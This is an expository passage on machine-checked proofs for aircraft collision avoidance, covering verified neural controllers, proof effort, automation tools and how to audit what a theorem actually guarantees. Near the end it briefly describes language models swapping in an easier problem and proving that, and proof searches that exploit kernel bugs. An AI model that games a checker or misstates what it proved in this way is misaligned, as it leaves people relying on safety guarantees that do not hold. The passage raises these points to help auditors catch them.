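In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues (2021) reused the safeable and critical regions for this purpose. They trained a small network to play a simplified game in which two aircraft fly towards each other at constant horizontal speed and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every time step. The intruder tries to hit the ownship, which must escape while changing altitude as little as possible. The ownship can accelerate slightly harder than the intruder.

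In a safeable state, any action leaves time to escape later, and in an unsafe state, no action guarantees escape. Critical states are therefore the only ones in which the network's choice determines whether escape is still guaranteed. If it chooses correctly in all of them, it avoids every collision in encounters that begin in a safeable or critical state.

Genin and colleagues divided the states into 23.2 million small cubes, of which only 185,000 were critical. For each critical cube, they calculated which accelerations would be safe. They then checked whether the network always chose one of these, using Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints. It did in 21,400 cubes, about 12%. More than 90% of the rest contained a counterexample. In a random sample of games, only 9.9% reached a critical cube, so ordinary simulation would rarely have tested the network's critical decisions.

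The general method of Teuber and colleagues links differential dynamic logic to network verifiers. It combines two formulas from a KeYmaera X proof: the loop invariant, which describes the states that the proved system can reach, and the ModelPlex monitor, which describes the permitted actions. For the toy car, the network must satisfy:

```
p > 0    →    p + T·v⁺ > 0

T = 0.5,  network computes v⁺ = −p:      p − 0.5p  =   0.5p  >  0     safe
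T = 0.5,  network computes v⁺ = −3p:     p − 1.5p  =  −0.5p  <  0     unsafe
```

If the network satisfies this condition for every state in the invariant, the original theorem also applies to the car it controls, with no limit on time. The verifier does not have to simulate the car's motion, and the car does not need a monitor for the network's decisions.

The networks in these studies compute a linear formula in each of many small regions, so a verifier can check them region by region. However, the safety conditions contain squares and products, and standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, first encloses the curved boundaries between linear ones and runs a standard verifier. It then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact condition.

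They applied Mosaic to the eight networks that imitate ACAS X, each with six layers of 45 units. Rewriting the condition in the obvious way could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic needed about 19,000. It proved two of the networks safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. For "do not climb", the exact check was necessary because the linear approximation alone had produced false counterexamples. Finding all the counterexamples for each of the six unsafe networks took 3.7 to 5.5 hours.

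The two safety results cover altitude differences of up to 8,000 ft, ownship vertical speeds of up to 100 ft/s, and times from 6 to 40 s before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. They also treat the network as an exact mathematical function, so the rounding problem arises again when the network runs on a computer.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to highway driving in 2025. After their network turned out to be unsafe, they trained another in traffic where other cars often made emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test drives behind a braking car without a crash, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard.

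In 221 of these cases, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, although the theorem says that braking is safe. The simulator had caused these crashes by moving the cars in discrete steps. Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s, and each step uses the speed at its start:

| Calculation | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Exact | 10 m |
| 100 steps per second | 10.05 m |
| 10 steps per second | 10.5 m |

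With an obstacle 10.2 m ahead, the coarse simulation showed a crash that would not happen. Using smaller simulation steps eliminated the false crashes, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

Other researchers verify the network and the vehicle's motion together, over a limited time. The benchmarks in *Closing the Loop* (2026) replace continuous motion with time steps, for example 20 steps of one second or 50 of 0.2 s. This method is easier to apply to a new vehicle because it needs no proved safe region, but its guarantee covers only the stepped model and ends with the last step. Researchers are also applying network verification to new kinds of aircraft. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) presents a case study on very small gliding drones.

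## The labour of modelling and proving, and how it is being reduced

Proving that a region is safe has so far taken specialists months of work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* estimates that the ACAS X proof in KeYmaera X took hundreds of hours of human interaction, as did Adler and Jeannin's proof for a turning drone. Three hundred hours is about two months of full-time work. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin worked on the paper and both proofs, so the estimate comes from someone who did the work.

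For the Coq library on turning aircraft, the published figure is its size, about 40,000 lines of proof script. Two well-known software proofs, both listed in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), give a way to convert lines into labour:

| Project | Lines of proof | Labour | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler | 42,000 | About 3 person-years | 14,000 |
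| seL4, an operating system kernel | 200,000 | About 20 person-years | 10,000 |

At these rates, the turning library would take three to four person-years. Line counts are a crude measure, though. In KeYmaera X, where rules for differential equations are built in, one theorem about a braking robot needed only a 12-line script.

### Where the time goes

Some of the labour goes into facts that a mathematician would take for granted. Kouskoulas and colleagues used Coquelicot, an add-on to Coq for real analysis, but still had to supply trigonometric definitions and identities that Coq's standard library lacked. They also had to define what "between" means for headings, which wrap around at 360°. An aircraft turning right from 350° to 20° passes through 10°, although the number 10 does not lie between 350 and 20. Later projects on turning flight can import this work instead of repeating it.

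Splitting a proof into cases adds time. The explicit formulas of Jeannin and colleagues have 16 numbered cases: six for the lower limit on the ownship's path, three for the pilot's delay, five for the upper limit and two for advice that lasts a limited time. The team saved work by building later regions from earlier ones. For example, the safeable region combines a region for the first ε seconds with one that starts at time ε and has no time limit. The team also proved that this combination makes the last two cases unnecessary.

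Arithmetic took most of the effort in the ACAS X proof. KeYmaera X reduces a question about motion to one about real numbers, which quantifier elimination can settle in principle, but the problem had 18 variables. The running time depends on the total number of variables, including constants such as the size of the puck. If it grew exactly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, then:

```
3 variables:              256 steps
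4 variables:           65,536 steps
5 variables:    4,294,967,296 steps
```

Removing one variable can make an intractable problem easy to solve. The user can do this by treating climbs and descents separately, so that the sign w disappears, or by giving an expression such as vlo − v a single name. Deleting assumptions that the current step doesn't need also helps. These steps don't require deep mathematics, but the user has to know which assumptions matter.

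### Proving with one formula and computing with another

Jeannin and colleagues say a major lesson of the project is that the implicit formula is better for proving safety, and the explicit one is better for checking the hundreds of billions of states in the ACAS X tables.

The difference comes from the structure of the proof. With the implicit version, the user only has to show that a new nominal trajectory never falls below the old one to prove that the aircraft stay in the safe region. With the explicit version, an encounter may start in any of four cases and be in any of the four after the motion, so the user must prove that each of up to 16 combinations is safe or impossible. The proof that the two formulas are equivalent also has many cases, but it compares the formulas in a single state, with no motion.

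Someone still has to find the explicit formula and prove the equivalence, which takes hundreds of hours according to the team's talk on *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*. The method they presented automates this work.

### Active corners

The method takes a convex polygon and a known path and produces a formula for every obstacle position that the polygon would hit. Suppose a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units tall has its centre on this path:

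```
y = −2x          for 0 ≤ x ≤ 5
y = x − 15       for x > 5
```

On the first leg, the rectangle moves down and to the right. Its top-right and bottom-left corners trace the two edges of the strip it sweeps, so they are the active corners. In general, a corner is active when the direction of travel lies between the directions of the two sides that meet there. If the polygon is symmetrical, the opposite corner is then active too.

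An obstacle between the two corner paths is above one and below the other. If each path is written as an expression that is positive above it and negative below it, the product of the two is negative between them:

```
top-right corner:       y = −2x + 5
bottom-left corner:     y = −2x − 5

hit if   (y + 2x − 5) · (y + 2x + 5)  ≤  0

obstacle at (3, −4):    (−3) × 7  = −21      hit
obstacle at (3, 1):       2 × 12  =  24      no collision on this leg
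```

This test alone would treat the leg as endless. The method therefore draws a line between the two active corners at each end of the leg, and applies the test only to obstacles between these two lines.

That leaves a gap where the path changes direction. When the centre reaches (5, −10), the rectangle covers heights from −11 to −9. An obstacle at (5, −10.9) is inside the rectangle but below the lines that mark the end of the first leg and the start of the second, so neither leg's test detects it. To close such gaps, the method also checks whether the obstacle is inside the whole polygon at the start of the path, at every point where the active corners change, and wherever the formula for the path changes. A proof on paper shows that the complete test misses no collisions and raises no false alarms.

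The path must lie in a plane and consist of finitely many smooth pieces, each giving y as a function of x or x as a function of y. The polygon must not rotate. A circle has to be replaced by a polygon drawn around it, which makes the region somewhat larger than necessary. For a circle with a radius of 500 ft, the corners of a surrounding regular hexagon are 577 ft from the centre. A polygon with more sides fits more closely but has more points where the active corners change.

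The team compared the method with Mathematica's quantifier elimination, using symbols instead of numbers for all dimensions and path parameters:

| Path | Shape | Active corners | Quantifier elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X: parabola, then a straight line | Rectangle | 0.57 s | 1.1 s |
| Drone: arc, then a straight line | Hexagon | 45 s | Unfinished after 8 hours |
| Two arcs joined by a line, then another line | Rectangle | 75 minutes | Unfinished after 8 hours |
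| Two arcs joined by a line, then another line | Hexagon | Unfinished after 8 hours | Unfinished after 8 hours |

With symbols, the program may be unable to determine whether the path changes formula before or after the active corners change. It then has to produce a version of the region for every possible order, and in the last row there were too many orders.

Quantifier elimination worked for the test in the first row, although it had been judged impractical for ACAS X, because the problem was smaller. The test covered a single type of climb advisory, and time had already dropped out of the equations. It is worth reducing the problem in this way and trying quantifier elimination on what remains before spending weeks deriving a region by hand.

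The half-second calculation also replaces only part of the ACAS X proof. It finds what a rectangle moving along one exact path would hit, so it treats the space above the path as safe. But a pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires, which could endanger an intruder above the path. A person still has to identify the worst-case path, keep only the part of the safe region below it, and prove that every pilot who follows the advisory stays on or above that path.

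### Changing a proved model without starting again

Models change during a project, and a small change can invalidate a long proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* reduces this cost with refinement, a relation between two programs:

```
α ≤ β :    every state that α can reach, β can reach too

if  α ≤ β  and  [β] Q,   then  [α] Q
```

If α refines β and nothing β can do is unsafe, then nothing α can do is unsafe either. Once β has been proved safe, the user has to prove only the refinement to obtain the safety theorem for α.

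The paper's case studies include the ACAS X model, which Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe with the implicit formula in its test. They wanted the same theorem with the explicit formula. The two formulas are equivalent only if the model's constants have sensible values, such as a positive minimum acceleration for the pilot. The standard replacement rule in KeYmaera X requires formulas that are equivalent in every state, so the team had to carry the condition by hand through the loop and every choice inside it, which took over 200 tactics.

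With refinement, the user selects the test and supplies the equivalence. A new tactic called `focus` works out what must be true at that point in the program, which here is that the constants still have sensible values. This is easy to prove because the program never changes them. The replacement now takes 16 tactics. Neither figure includes the original safety proof or the proof of equivalence, so the saving applies to one step of the project.

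A second case study converts an idealised controller into a realistic one. A car must not pass position m. It can brake at B and accelerate at A. In the ideal version, the controller notices the exact moment when the car reaches its braking point. In the realistic version, it may check only once every T seconds:

```
ideal:        may accelerate if  x < m − v²/(2B)
realistic:    may accelerate if  x < m − v²/(2B) − (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)
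```

At 10 m/s, with B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the ideal controller may accelerate until the car is 10 m from the point m, and the realistic one until it is 11.4 m away. The robot's braking condition also gives 11.4 m.

Four refinements turn the ideal model into the one with a clock. They remove an unnecessary part of the ideal model, add the clock, tighten the test, and finally let the car move for up to T seconds between decisions. Each takes about 5 to 10 manual steps. The designer can therefore experiment with the ideal model, which is easier to prove safe, and deal with the clock only after the design has settled.

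### Automation in Isabelle

A general-purpose prover has no built-in rules for moving vehicles, but its users can add them. Huerta y Munive and colleagues have done this for Isabelle/HOL with a framework called IsaVODEs. Their proof about an aircraft avoiding an intruder in level flight is about twenty lines long, and most of them call automatic methods:

| Method | What it does in the aircraft proof |
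|---|---|
| `wlp_full` | Works out what is true after each choice of straight flight or turning |
| `dInv` | Checks that the proposed invariant stays true along the differential equations |
| `dWeaken` | Leaves only the task of showing that the invariant excludes a collision |
| Sledgehammer | Searches for a proof of the remaining inequality, using external provers |

For the turning case, the external solver Z3 found the final proof using trigonometric facts from Isabelle's library. The user still had to supply the model and both invariants.

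The framework can also ask Mathematica or SageMath to solve a differential equation. For y′ = ay + b with y = c at the start, such a program might propose:

```
y = (b/a + c)·e^(at) − b/a          where a ≠ 0
```

Isabelle accepts a proposed solution to a differential equation only after differentiating the formula to check that it satisfies the equation, checking that its starting value is correct and confirming that no other solution exists.

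The framework also saves work by identifying which variables an equation can change and automatically preserving facts about the others, so the user doesn't have to prove again that, say, the intruder's speed is still constant. On a large set of standard problems, Huerta y Munive and colleagues found that the framework performed at least as well as specialised provers on the essential tasks.

KeYmaera X offers comparable help. Ishii singles out two of its automatic tactics as particularly useful for the Autoware proof, one for quantifier elimination and one for differential equations.

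### Proofs by language models

Language models can now write entire proofs without the close supervision they needed until recently. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that completed many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof contains 13 million lines in the proof assistant Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude was formalising an argument mathematicians already knew. Several steps in the work on collision avoidance also have an informal argument but no formal proof. One is the search for critical points that gives the conflict interval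 of two turning aircraft.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a larger project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, 4,500 times the length of the turning library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They are written in Rocq, the successor to Coq, which was used for the aircraft proofs. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Because machine-written proofs can be very long, line counts are no longer a good measure of human labour.

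Neither project involved moving vehicles. The nearest evidence is the five hybrid-system proofs that GPT-5 wrote for Kabra and colleagues, for about $16 or less each. A long proof about aircraft combines real analysis, many cases and heavy arithmetic. There is no obvious reason why it should be harder for current models than Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has yet reported what such a proof costs.

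Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models well because the proof checker rejects any false step and the model has to try again. People need to read the theorem, but not the millions of lines of proof. As proofs become easier to produce, Kleppmann argues, the difficulty shifts to stating correctly what the software should do.

### The cost of a faithful model

The software project largely avoided that difficulty. Developers had already written fuzz tests, which feed large numbers of unusual inputs to each library, and Claude turned these tests into theorems stating that the program never crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only inputs of less than 64 MB and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Pilots are harder to model than processors because nobody publishes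 exact rules for their behaviour, as processor designers do for each instruction.

Such choices had a large effect in the ACAS X work. In the earlier example of an advisory to climb, allowing for a pilot who reacts late and badly lowered the intruder's highest safe position by almost 1,000 ft. KeYmaera X accepted proofs of both models, so choosing between them requires evidence about how real pilots respond.

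A team can also model the wrong problem accurately, as Jeannin and colleagues did when they left later advisories out of their first safe regions. They learned of this from the ACAS X engineers, and a faster proof would not have revealed it. A new project can reduce this risk by showing engineers a few calculated encounters before attempting a proof.

Researchers are trying to automate part of the modelling too. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) examines whether language models can turn a description of motion into a formal model. This task has no equivalent of the proof checker to confirm that the formal model matches the description. If the formal model leaves out the pilot's delay, it is still a valid hybrid program, and its safety theorem may even be easier to prove.

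Careful modelling at the start saves labour later, especially if the model uses symbols instead of fixed numbers. For the ACAS X proofs, the cost of a change depends on where it occurs:

| Change | Work needed |
|---|---|
| A different puck size, pilot delay or target speed | Put the new numbers into the proved formula |
| A new version of the score table | Run the comparison again |
| An equivalent formula in the same test | Prove the equivalence and a short refinement |
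| An intruder that changes its vertical speed | Build a new model, then prove it safe |

The first two changes need no new proof, and refinement helps most with the third. For the last, language models may soon do most of the proving, but people who know how aircraft fly will still have to decide what the intruder is allowed to do.

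## Judging what a finished proof guarantees

Once a proof assistant has accepted a proof, the logic is rarely wrong. The greater risk is that the theorem doesn't mean what people think it means, or that real aircraft don't satisfy its assumptions.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a million independent simulated encounters end without a collision. The collision rate p may still be above zero, but it can't be very large:

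```
chance of no collision in a million encounters:    (1 − p)^1,000,000
this chance falls to 5% when                       p ≈ 3 / 1,000,000
```

With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore at most about 3 in a million. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion encounters without a collision. Katz and colleagues describe importance sampling, which reduces the number of encounters needed by making dangerous ones more common in the simulation and then correcting the result for the change.

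Flight tests are far too few for such statistics. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in its two main developmental tests. Even 279 randomly sampled encounters without an NMAC would show only that the rate is below about 1.1%, and the team had chosen encounters in which the aircraft would stay safely apart. It flew them to check the simulation against reality and to find problems that pilots noticed.

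The statistical limit also applies only to the kind of encounter sampled. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reprint NMAC rates from three sets of simulated encounters:

| Set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, modelled on US radar data | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% |

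The same version of ACAS Xa has a rate more than 100 times as high in the last set as in the first.

Ghorbal and colleagues point out that testing seven variables at 1,000 values each already requires 10²¹ combinations, while a proof also covers all the values in between. But a proof applies only to its model, and it doesn't estimate how often aircraft depart from that model or what happens when they do. Ghorbal and colleagues therefore recommend using proofs to complement testing, simulation and flight tests, not to replace them.

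### Searching for failures and computing their probability

Adaptive stress testing actively searches for failures. Lee and colleagues ran a prototype of ACAS X in a simulator where aircraft could turn, change speed and climb or descend unpredictably. A search algorithm chose the random events and scored each run higher if the aircraft came closer together and if the events were more likely, so the search gradually moved towards the most probable near mid-air collision (NMAC).

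The search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 encounters. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory, and the pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. In another, the intruder was turning at about one and a half times the standard rate. The theorem of Jeannin and colleagues doesn't apply to the second case, because it assumes a constant relative horizontal velocity. The result for the other 82 encounters is inconclusive because the search may have missed an NMAC, and a failed attempt at a proof is inconclusive too.

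Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of failure in a simplified model with finitely many states. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) applied it to an early version of ACAS X. From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,400. If the pilot always obeyed at once, the worst case was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 43 million. The method examines every state of the model, including rare ones, but the model covers only a grid of selected altitudes and climb rates. The estimated risk fell as the researchers made the grid finer, which suggests but doesn't prove that a coarse grid overstates the danger.

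Neither method can prove that a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is impossible for every real-valued state, but unlike a theorem, both can show which failures deserve attention first.

### Read the theorem itself

Suppose a report states that two aircraft never have an NMAC, and the Coq file contains this theorem:

```
Theorem no_nmac : forall s : State, safe s ->
  forall n : nat, ~ NMAC s (INR n).
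```

The type `nat` contains only the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and `INR` converts them to real numbers. The theorem therefore rules out an NMAC at 0 s, 1 s, 2 s and so on. An intruder that passes 480 ft to one side at 800 ft/s is within 500 ft for only 0.35 s, so an NMAC can begin and end between two of those moments. The repair is to change the second line:

```
  forall t : R, t >= 0 -> ~ NMAC s t.
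```

The definitions of `State`, `safe` and `NMAC` need the same attention. In the Isabelle/HOL example of planar flight, a collision meant that both aircraft were at exactly the same point.

Coq can also add premises that are not visible where the theorem appears. If the author states the theorem inside a section, a block of text with shared assumptions, Coq adds the assumptions the theorem uses to its statement when the section ends. Running `Check no_nmac` after that point prints the complete statement. A discussion on the Rocq forum, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, lists such hidden assumptions among the common ways to prove the wrong thing. One participant says that the kernel checks the proofs but people are responsible for the statements.

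Checking exactly what was proved matters more when a language model writes the proof. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may replace the original problem with an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent. It is safest for the person who needs the guarantee to approve the statement before the proving starts, and to check at the end that it hasn't changed.

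### Check that the premises can be met

If no situation satisfies a theorem's premises, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. In this example, h is the ownship's height above a level intruder and a is its upward acceleration:

```
Theorem climb_is_safe : forall h a t : R,
  a >= 8 -> a <= 1/2 -> t >= 0 -> h + a * t * t / 2 > 100.
Proof. intros. lra. Qed.
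```

The theorem's minimum acceleration is in ft/s², but its maximum is a multiple of g. No number is both at least 8 and at most 1/2, so the assumptions contradict each other and Coq would accept a proof of any conclusion from them. It therefore accepts this proof that the two aircraft are more than 100 ft apart, even if they are at the same altitude.

With the maximum in ft/s² too, the proof fails, which reveals that the author also forgot to require any separation at the start. Here is a correct statement, followed by a test of its premises:

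```
Theorem climb_is_safe : forall h a t : R,
  h > 100 -> a >= 8 -> a <= 16 -> t >= 0 -> h + a * t * t / 2 > 100.
```

Example premises_can_hold : exists h a t : R,
  h > 100 /\ a >= 8 /\ a <= 16 /\ t >= 0.
Proof. exists 200, 10, 5. repeat split; lra. Qed.
```

The example gives one set of values that meets all the premises. For a real project, values from a recorded flight make a better test than invented ones.

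In KeYmaera X, a theorem [α] Q is also vacuous if the program α has no runs:

```
faulty:     x = 10  →  [ v := *;  ?(v > 0 ∧ v < 0);  { x′ = v } ]   x > 1,000
repaired:   x = 10  →  [ v := *;  ?(v > 0);          { x′ = v } ]   x ≥ 10
```

No velocity passes the test in the first program. Jeannin and colleagues avoided this problem in their ACAS X model by including the choice `?true`, which always lets the system keep its current advisory, so it never gets stuck.

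A user can test a model for this fault by adding a clock, t′ = 1, and proving ⟨α⟩ t ≥ 1, which means that at least one run lasts a second or more. Proving only that a run exists is not enough, because a loop may repeat zero times and a differential equation may run for zero seconds, so even a badly broken model often has a run in which nothing happens.

### List the physical assumptions

The next step is to write down everything the theorem assumes about aircraft and pilots, and to find out how often each assumption fails in flight. For the ACAS X safe regions, the list begins like this:

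| Assumption | What would break it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot complies within 5 s, at g/4 or more | A late, weak or opposite response | Vertical speed after recorded advisories |
| Relative horizontal velocity is constant | Either aircraft turns or changes speed | Radar tracks of the last minute |
| The intruder keeps its vertical speed | It levels off at its assigned altitude | Altitude records |
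| Positions and speeds are exact | Rounded altitudes, errors in bearing | Tracker output compared with true positions |
| There is one intruder | A third aircraft is close by | Counts of encounters with several aircraft |

Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption can fail. An aircraft climbing or descending fast may be more likely to level off than to continue.

Assumptions about how quickly pilots respond vary widely. Lee and colleagues assumed that every pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly 5 s. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, a pilot who has not yet responded begins to do so with probability 1/6 each second, so (5/6)⁵, or 40%, of pilots have not responded after 5 s, and 16% have not after 10 s. Both are modelling choices, so neither shows how often real pilots take longer than 5 s. Better evidence is available from a monitoring programme, described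 by Katz and colleagues, that collects the reports TCAS and ACAS X broadcast whenever they issue a resolution advisory, together with the tracks of nearby aircraft.

Wind matters more for some theorems than for others. A steady wind carries two aircraft along equally, so it doesn't change the distance between them. But it can blow a drone towards an obstacle fixed to the ground, even as the drone turns to avoid it. A wind of 20 ft/s pushes the drone 200 ft towards the obstacle in 10 s, two fifths of the 500 ft separation in the earlier example.

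Often the theorem can absorb an imperfection. Suppose a tracker rounds the altitude difference to the nearest 100 ft. Let h be the true difference, hm the rounded one and v the rate at which the gap grows:

```
faulty:     hm > 100  and  v ≥ 0
            →  for every t ≥ 0:   hm + vt > 100

repaired:   hm > 150  and  |h − hm| ≤ 50  and  v ≥ 0
            →  for every t ≥ 0:   h + vt > 100
```

The first theorem is true, but it is about the numbers on the display. If hm is 100.5 because of some later calculation, the aircraft may be only 51 ft apart. The second theorem is about the aircraft themselves. An error in v is harder to allow for because its effect grows with time. After 30 s, an error of 2 ft/s becomes 60 ft.

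If three assumptions fail in 5%, 2% and 1% of encounters, all three hold in at least 92%. The other encounters, up to 8%, may be disproportionately dangerous. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, the vast majority of near mid-air collisions occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or not at all. A theorem that assumed an immediate response would have covered very little of the collision risk in that model.

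### List the axioms and the trusted tools

A proof assistant accepts an axiom without proof, so one false axiom is enough to prove anything. Formulas for tangents and closest approach contain square roots, and an author in a hurry might add this:

```
Axiom sqrt_positive : forall x : R, sqrt x > 0.

Theorem always_separated : forall h : R, h > 100.
Proof.
  intro h. pose proof (sqrt_positive 0) as H.
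  rewrite sqrt_0 in H. lra.
Qed.
```

The axiom is false for x = 0, where it implies that 0 > 0. From that, Coq can prove that every altitude difference exceeds 100 ft. The fix is to delete the axiom and use the library theorem `sqrt_lt_R0`, which requires x to be positive.

The command `Print Assumptions always_separated` would list `sqrt_positive`. It also lists any lemma whose proof the author skipped with the command `Admitted`. For theorems about motion, the list is rarely empty even when nothing is wrong, because Coq's real numbers themselves rest on axioms. Rocq Prover's *Library Stdlib.Reals.ClassicalDedekindReals* names three:

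| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `funext` | Two functions that give the same result for every input are equal |
| `sig_forall_dec` | If each natural number can be tested for a property, either some number fails or all of them pass |
| `sig_not_dec` | For every statement P, either "not P" holds or "not not P" does |

All three assumptions are standard in ordinary mathematics. Coq has to assume them because no program could make the last two decisions in every case. An auditor can therefore accept these assumptions and investigate any others.

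KeYmaera X needs a different check because it relies on Mathematica or Z3 for real arithmetic. Jeannin and colleagues used Mathematica's quantifier elimination, so a bug there could have let a false theorem pass even if the prover's core is correct. General quantifier elimination returned a wrong answer for one of the drone problems described earlier.

KeYmaera X could in principle require evidence for arithmetic results and check that evidence itself. According to *Pegasus* (2020), the prover can do this for an important class of arithmetic problems, but the method is competitive only with second-tier solvers. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* says that procedures that produce full proofs can handle only problems with few variables. The ACAS X proof had 18 variables. A practical compromise is to give the same arithmetic problems to a second, unrelated solver and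 investigate any disagreement.

Kernels have bugs too. According to the security mailing list Openwall (2026), both the kernel of the proof assistant Lean and an independent checker accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that appeared on 25 July 2026. Three days later, a researcher traced the disproof to a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because AI systems are good at finding these bugs.

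Rocq has similar problems. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a way to hide an unsafe step from `Print Assumptions` in versions up to 9.2.0, though the separate checker `coqchk` rejects the resulting file. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* records another flaw that allows a proof of a contradiction and is also not reported by `Print Assumptions`. It had no fix at the time. Coq's list of critical bugs includes a section for unfixed ones. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) shows that a further flaw was fixed in October with packages of version 9.3.0.

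These flaws depend on unusual constructions, which a person proving facts about parabolas is unlikely to write by accident. A system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find such a construction. Anyone relying on a machine-written proof should therefore recompile the files with a current version, run `coqchk` and look for language features that the subject doesn't need.

### Check that ordinary flight passes

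A theorem can be true, free of doubtful axioms and still useless because its condition rejects nearly every real flight. Suppose an intruder is h feet above a level ownship, and the theorem has to cover the next 40 s:

```
intruder may descend at up to 10,000 ft/min:    h > 100 + 167 × 40     =  about 6,770 ft
intruder may descend at up to 500 ft/min:       h > 100 + 8.3 × 40     =  about 430 ft
```

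Controllers routinely let aircraft pass 1,000 ft apart in altitude. The first condition rejects all these encounters, so a warning system based on it would sound almost constantly in busy airspace. The second condition accepts them, but its guarantee covers only intruders flying nearly level. An auditor should ask for both versions if both matter, and for evidence of how many intruders fly level enough for the second to apply.

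The best way to test a condition is to run it on a large set of ordinary encounters. Lee and colleagues report a set of 175,184 encounters in which both aircraft fly level, exactly 500 ft apart in altitude. TCAS issued 14,912 corrective alerts in these encounters, and ACAS Xa issued 9,919. All of the encounters would fail the first condition above and satisfy the second.

As with the ACAS X safe regions, though, a rejected encounter isn't necessarily dangerous.

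### How proofs count in certification

DO-333, RTCA's 2011 supplement to its software standard DO-178C, sets the rules for using proofs as evidence for aircraft software. It lets a manufacturer meet some objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. The manufacturer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify the method's soundness, and state and justify every assumption. The audit above produces much of the required material. Even with a proof, the manufacturer must still test the compiled software on its target computer. A tool may also need qualification if nobody checks its output.

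DO-333 deals with whether software meets its requirements. The theorems about ACAS X address the earlier question of whether the required advice is safe. According to Katz and colleagues, committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers agreed on a standard that includes the ACAS Xa logic as Julia code, and the FAA then told manufacturers, in an order, how to build compliant equipment. A company that faithfully copies a flawed table still complies with the standard. Proofs about the advice are therefore most useful while the committees are still reviewing the design, when they also hear from independent evaluators.

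Katz and colleagues list formal methods among the ways to validate such a system, alongside simulation and flight tests. The approval process they described in 2025 does not require a machine-checked proof at any step.

A proof can also support an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, explain that such a case breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Safety standards often call for one, including ISO 26262 for cars. For a collision avoidance system, part of the argument might look like this:

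```
Claim:        an encounter leads to an NMAC with probability below 1 in 10,000

  Claim 1:      there is no NMAC if the theorem's assumptions hold
  Evidence:     the proof, and a proof that the software gives only advice it covers

  Claim 2:      the assumptions fail in at most 8% of encounters
  Evidence:     flight records

  Claim 3:      in those encounters, at most 1 in 1,000 leads to an NMAC
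  Evidence:     simulation and stress tests

Result:       0.08 × 1/1,000  =  8 in 100,000
```

With these invented figures, all the remaining risk comes from encounters the theorem does not cover. Someone who stopped after Claim 1 would wrongly conclude that the risk is zero.

Evidence also goes out of date. Yan and colleagues note that engineers often change a system without verifying it again, so an assurance case may contain results for a version no longer in use. In their method, engineers write requirements in restricted English. Software then translates these into formal statements, sends each one to a suitable checker and adds the result to the assurance case. They tried it on robotic systems, including a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. When a requirement changes, a person still has to write the new one.

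### A theorem about a model

Critics object that a proof about a model guarantees little about the world. Pilots hesitate, trackers make errors, and the equations leave out most of what happens in a cockpit. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS performed as intended, according to Katz and colleagues. Even a perfect proof that TCAS met its specification would not have prevented the collision.

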